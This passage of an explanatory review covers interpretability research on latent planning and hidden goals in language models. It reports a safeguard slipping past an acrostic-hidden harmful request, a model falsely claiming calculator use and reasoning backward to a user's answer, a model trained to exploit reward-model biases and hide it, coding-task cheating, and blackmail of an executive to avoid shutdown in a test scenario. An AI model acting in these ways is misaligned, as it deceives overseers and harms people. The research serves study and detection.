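The attribution graph contained both routes. On the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The shorter route connected Dallas directly to Austin. To test the Texas step, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

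This is reasoning within the activations, but it isn't planning in the sense used for rhymes, because the model computes the next token from the question and no later word shapes an earlier one. It does show that a model can work out an intermediate result and use it within one forward pass, which latent planning of any complexity would require.

Haiku doesn't always combine the relevant information before it writes. In one test of its safeguards, a prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words. Haiku spelled the word correctly, but in the graph each letter contributed to the output separately, and the model never formed a representation of the whole word. It started to answer the harmful request and refused only after its first sentence.

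### Working back from a suggested answer

Another of the team's examples comes closer to planning. Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it cannot calculate that cosine. Without a hint, it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. When the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5.

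The graph traced the 0.8 to the user's 4 and to the multiplication by 5 still to come. Suppressing the features for either number, or for dividing by 5, moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's written reasoning consistently ended at the new one. In a similar problem with a square root that Haiku could calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

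In the Dallas example, the model works forward from the prompt. Here the intended final answer determines a number that the model writes earlier, much as "rabbit" influenced the words before it. This is a very limited kind of backward planning, because the user supplied the target, the model had only one step to work back through, and the graph does not show it considering other values for the cosine. Lindsey and colleagues also could not explain why the model used the hint. It may have been trying to agree with the user, or training may have taught it to rely on any answer it is given.

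### The Jacobian lens

Attribution graphs are a slow way to find unwritten steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a faster tool, the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations at any token and layer into a ranked list of words.

A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in one list changes when one slightly changes each number in another. Here the first list is h_final, the activations in the last layer, and the second is h_ℓ, the activations in an earlier layer ℓ. The researchers measured the effect of position t on itself and on every later position t′, and averaged the results over 1,000 passages of text:

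J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

The model's own output stage, W_U, then converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its output. The top words on the list are those the activations tend to make the model write, immediately or later.

The averaging separates a concept from its use in one text. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in each of 1,000 passages. It raises the score of "eight" by 1 in a single passage about legs and doesn't change it in the others. The averages are 0.3 and 0.001, so the lens labels the direction "spider".

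An older method, the logit lens, applies the network's output stage directly to an earlier layer. It works well near the end of a network but poorly further back. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compared the two methods on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while "spider" did not appear in the logit lens until after layer 26.

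At each layer, the lens assigns each token in the vocabulary its own direction, but only about 25 directions are meaningfully active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that such small combinations of directions can produce. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, and it has readable content only from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the output. Gurnee and colleagues compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought. The J-space matters for planning if the model uses these representations to work out what comes next.

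### Changing an unwritten step

One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, the answer became "6".

Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers. If the animal swap had changed the answer directly, because the "spider" direction contained a little of "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

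The researchers also represented each unwritten concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied it. They split this representation into the part within the J-space and the rest, which was much larger. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, but in only 6% when they held the relevant J-space contents fixed. So a small part of the representation has most of the effect on the answer.

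The lens also showed longer chains of steps. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 highest, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49. In a rhyming couplet, replacing the planned word "fight" with "light" also changed the word before it from "coming" to "morning", so Haiku is not the only Claude model that can write towards a planned word.

In one experiment, the prompt included a list of past choices between A and B, whether the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and an instruction to consider repeating or switching its choice. By the end of the prompt, the lens showed words for the appropriate strategy, such as "repeat" or "switch". Swapping the two sets of words reversed the model's choice. The model had therefore settled on a strategy before choosing the letter that carried it out. Both strategies appeared in the prompt, though, and choosing between them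 required no prediction of what would happen next.

To test which tasks depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed its ten strongest directions at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. When the removal covered the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before, and milder versions of the removal left most of its next-word predictions on ordinary text unchanged. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The removal hurt performance on school mathematics much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

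The same fact can influence a model by two routes. After reading a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo instead. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Well-practised writing seems to bypass the representations that the model uses for less routine questions, so a search of the J-space might miss a goal that influences the model by the other route.

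### What the lens can miss

Gurnee and colleagues describe several limits. The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, and some of its word lists make no sense. It also ranks words without showing how they are related. This is a serious gap for studying plans, because the steps of a plan have an order, and "key", "door" and "exit" could describe a route or just a room. The researchers also cannot predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

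The swaps also often fail. One test measured whether a single change could redirect several kinds of question, such as replacing "France" with "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents. Of 192 swaps, 76 produced the expected answer, and doubling the strength of the change raised this to 101. Swaps failed most often where the original concept was only weakly present.

The model may also have little room to compare alternatives. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed about six of them at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. The experiments so far show short chains of steps, with no sign of a search through many possible futures, although *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) suggests that the J-space emerged because it is useful for flexible planning.

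Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, an outside interpretability researcher, to write *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Nanda's team reproduced some findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda found the two-step swaps and the repeat-or-switch experiment especially convincing, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and wrongly detect others. Nanda considers it better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. The lens shows which intermediate results a model holds, but little about how the model computes them. Nanda still values such tools as a backup to reading what models write, because larger models can do more in a single forward pass.

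*Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* summarises harsher criticism by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who argues that the older logit lens already finds much of the same structure and that the researchers drew the boundaries of the workspace after seeing the results. Gurnee and colleagues partly concede both points. These objections weaken the case for a distinct workspace more than the case for unwritten steps. The evidence for those steps comes from changing them, and the Dallas experiment supports their existence with a different method.

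### Models trained to have a hidden objective

To check whether such tools can find a goal, researchers need a model whose goal they already know. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one that exploits biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained the model on invented documents about these biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit biases it had only read about, including new ones described in the prompt.

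Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in this model that represented the biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, whatever the subject, but in only one of 100 cases when they presented the same text without the format of a conversation with an assistant. They then suppressed this feature and several related ones:

| Behaviour | Directly trained? | Normal rate | Rate with features suppressed |
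|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem just written | No | 48% | 12% |
| Advising the user to call 911, after a list of law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Advising the user to vote, after the same list | Yes | 56% | 0% |

Here, changing the internal representation clearly changed the behaviour, but it is less clear that the representation works as a goal. The model may predict that a verse will score well with the reward model and write it for that reason. Or it may have learned a list of biases and look up the one that fits the subject, without predicting a score.

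A fourth example looks more like habit. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", which training had directly encouraged. The strongest paths to this answer led from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, without passing through the bias features. The bias features still had some influence, because strongly suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". The model had apparently learned both a general strategy and a fixed response, as the rats in the lever experiments had.

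The Jacobian lens also detected the hidden objective. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" were often among the lens's top 25 words, even when the user asked for 17 times 23. They never appeared in a comparison model without the objective. Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether removing these words changed the answers.

They also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary programming requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the model began to answer. These words were already prominent after the model had trained on documents describing such cheating, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. The words could therefore reflect the subject of those documents rather than an intention to cheat. Nanda raises a similar concern about the model with the hidden objective, because training a model on a narrow subject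 can make it represent that subject all the time.

The researchers changed how Sonnet 4.5, a model without a planted goal, interpreted a test scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the directions for words suggesting that the scenario was staged. Nanda considers this result less reliable than the two-step swaps, because the change may only have stopped the model from writing that it was being tested, which would affect everything it wrote afterwards.

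Another experiment came closer to giving a model a new goal. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write about principles such as honesty whenever someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. They trained only these responses, then tested the model without interruption on reports about software bugs that it had supposedly fabricated. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised the score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score. On a second test of deception, the removal reversed only part of the improvement. The new representations influenced what the model reported, but they could do so even if the model did not choose among possible reports by how honest they were.

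### Measuring goal-directedness

Another approach starts from behaviour. Poor results can mean that a model lacks ability or that it isn't using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by defining goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

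In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, but each measurement of a block's height was noisy. The researchers tested each model on measuring alone to estimate the best result it could achieve. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm, the model measures well enough to reach 16.8 cm, and it actually reaches 16.2 cm. It gained 1.2 cm of a possible 1.8 cm over random choices, so its score is 0.67.

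Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when the task also involved other steps. Encouraging prompts helped a little. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The measure also doesn't identify why a model persists. Everitt and colleagues considered using the number of measurements as a separate sign of goal-directedness, but noted that a language model can get stuck repeating an action, so a high count could be a habit.

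Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with probes. GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in grids with walls, and its prompt showed the whole grid. Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal.

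A probe recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the recovered map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map and not from a failure to pursue the goal. Some of this agreement is probably chance, because two of the four moves are often equally good. Before the model had written any reasoning, another probe predicted all five of its next moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But changing the activations at the positions where the researchers had read the map did not change the moves, so the model may not have been using the map or the plan at those positions to choose its moves.

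Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and its path through one maze fits all three. If the maze contains no cheese, even random wandering is consistent with wanting some. Examining the mouse's brain does not remove the problem, because researchers must still decide which goal a brain state represents. An experiment can still narrow the possibilities, for example by replacing the cheese with other food. Similar changes to a language model's situation are the best hope of finding out what kind of goal it has.

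### Goal, role or habit

The extra verses from the model with the hidden objective have at least three possible explanations. The model may pursue high scores and add verses because it predicts that they will raise its score. It may instead predict what an assistant that wanted high scores would write, as it might for a character in a story. Or training may have made verses a habitual response to requests for poems.

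The changed-environment test from the first section could help to separate these explanations. Suppose the model learned that the reward models now marked such verses down. The researchers could also ask it to play a character that doesn't care about scores:

| Explanation | If verses now lower the score | If the model plays a character indifferent to scores |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stops adding verses and looks for something else that scores well | Still favours high-scoring answers where it can |
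| Role | Stops, if the character would know and care | Stops seeking high scores |
| Habit | Keeps adding verses until further training | Keeps adding verses after most poems |

The first change should reveal a habit, but it does little to distinguish a model that has a goal from one playing a role, because a model that predicts a goal-seeking character well will adapt just as the character would. The second change is more useful for this, although a model with its own goal might still play the part convincingly.

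The internal evidence is also ambiguous. When Sonnet 4.5 played other characters, the lens often showed "fictional" and "disclaimer" at the start of its turn, but not when it answered as Claude. Such words could help identify a role the model has taken on for one conversation, but they would help less if the role were the assistant itself, which is also a character the model learned in training. Lindsey and colleagues think training tied the hidden objective to this character, which would explain why the bias feature was active in every conversation.

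Researchers have run only parts of this test. The hidden-objective model responded to newly described biases in ways it had never practised, which is evidence against pure habit. But learning a new way to score well is easier than giving up an old one, and these studies do not report how the model behaves when a bias it has practised exploiting disappears or reverses.

The closest test of that kind is the grid experiment, in which Arghal and colleagues removed the locked door but left the key, so fetching it served no purpose. GPT-OSS-20B still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. It left the key alone in the other 83%, so it was not just following a rule to collect keys. The researchers suspect that the remaining attraction comes from text about games, where keys usually matter. This would fit either a habit or a prediction of what players do.

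Even the successful runs are weak evidence of latent planning. The prompt showed that the door was gone, so the model could have learned to treat grids without doors differently. The model also wrote out its reasoning before each move and may have identified the key as useless in that text. A stricter test would require the model to answer without writing out its reasoning first, and would change whether an action serves the goal in a way that training had not covered. It would then alter the model's representation of the goal to see whether its choice changed.
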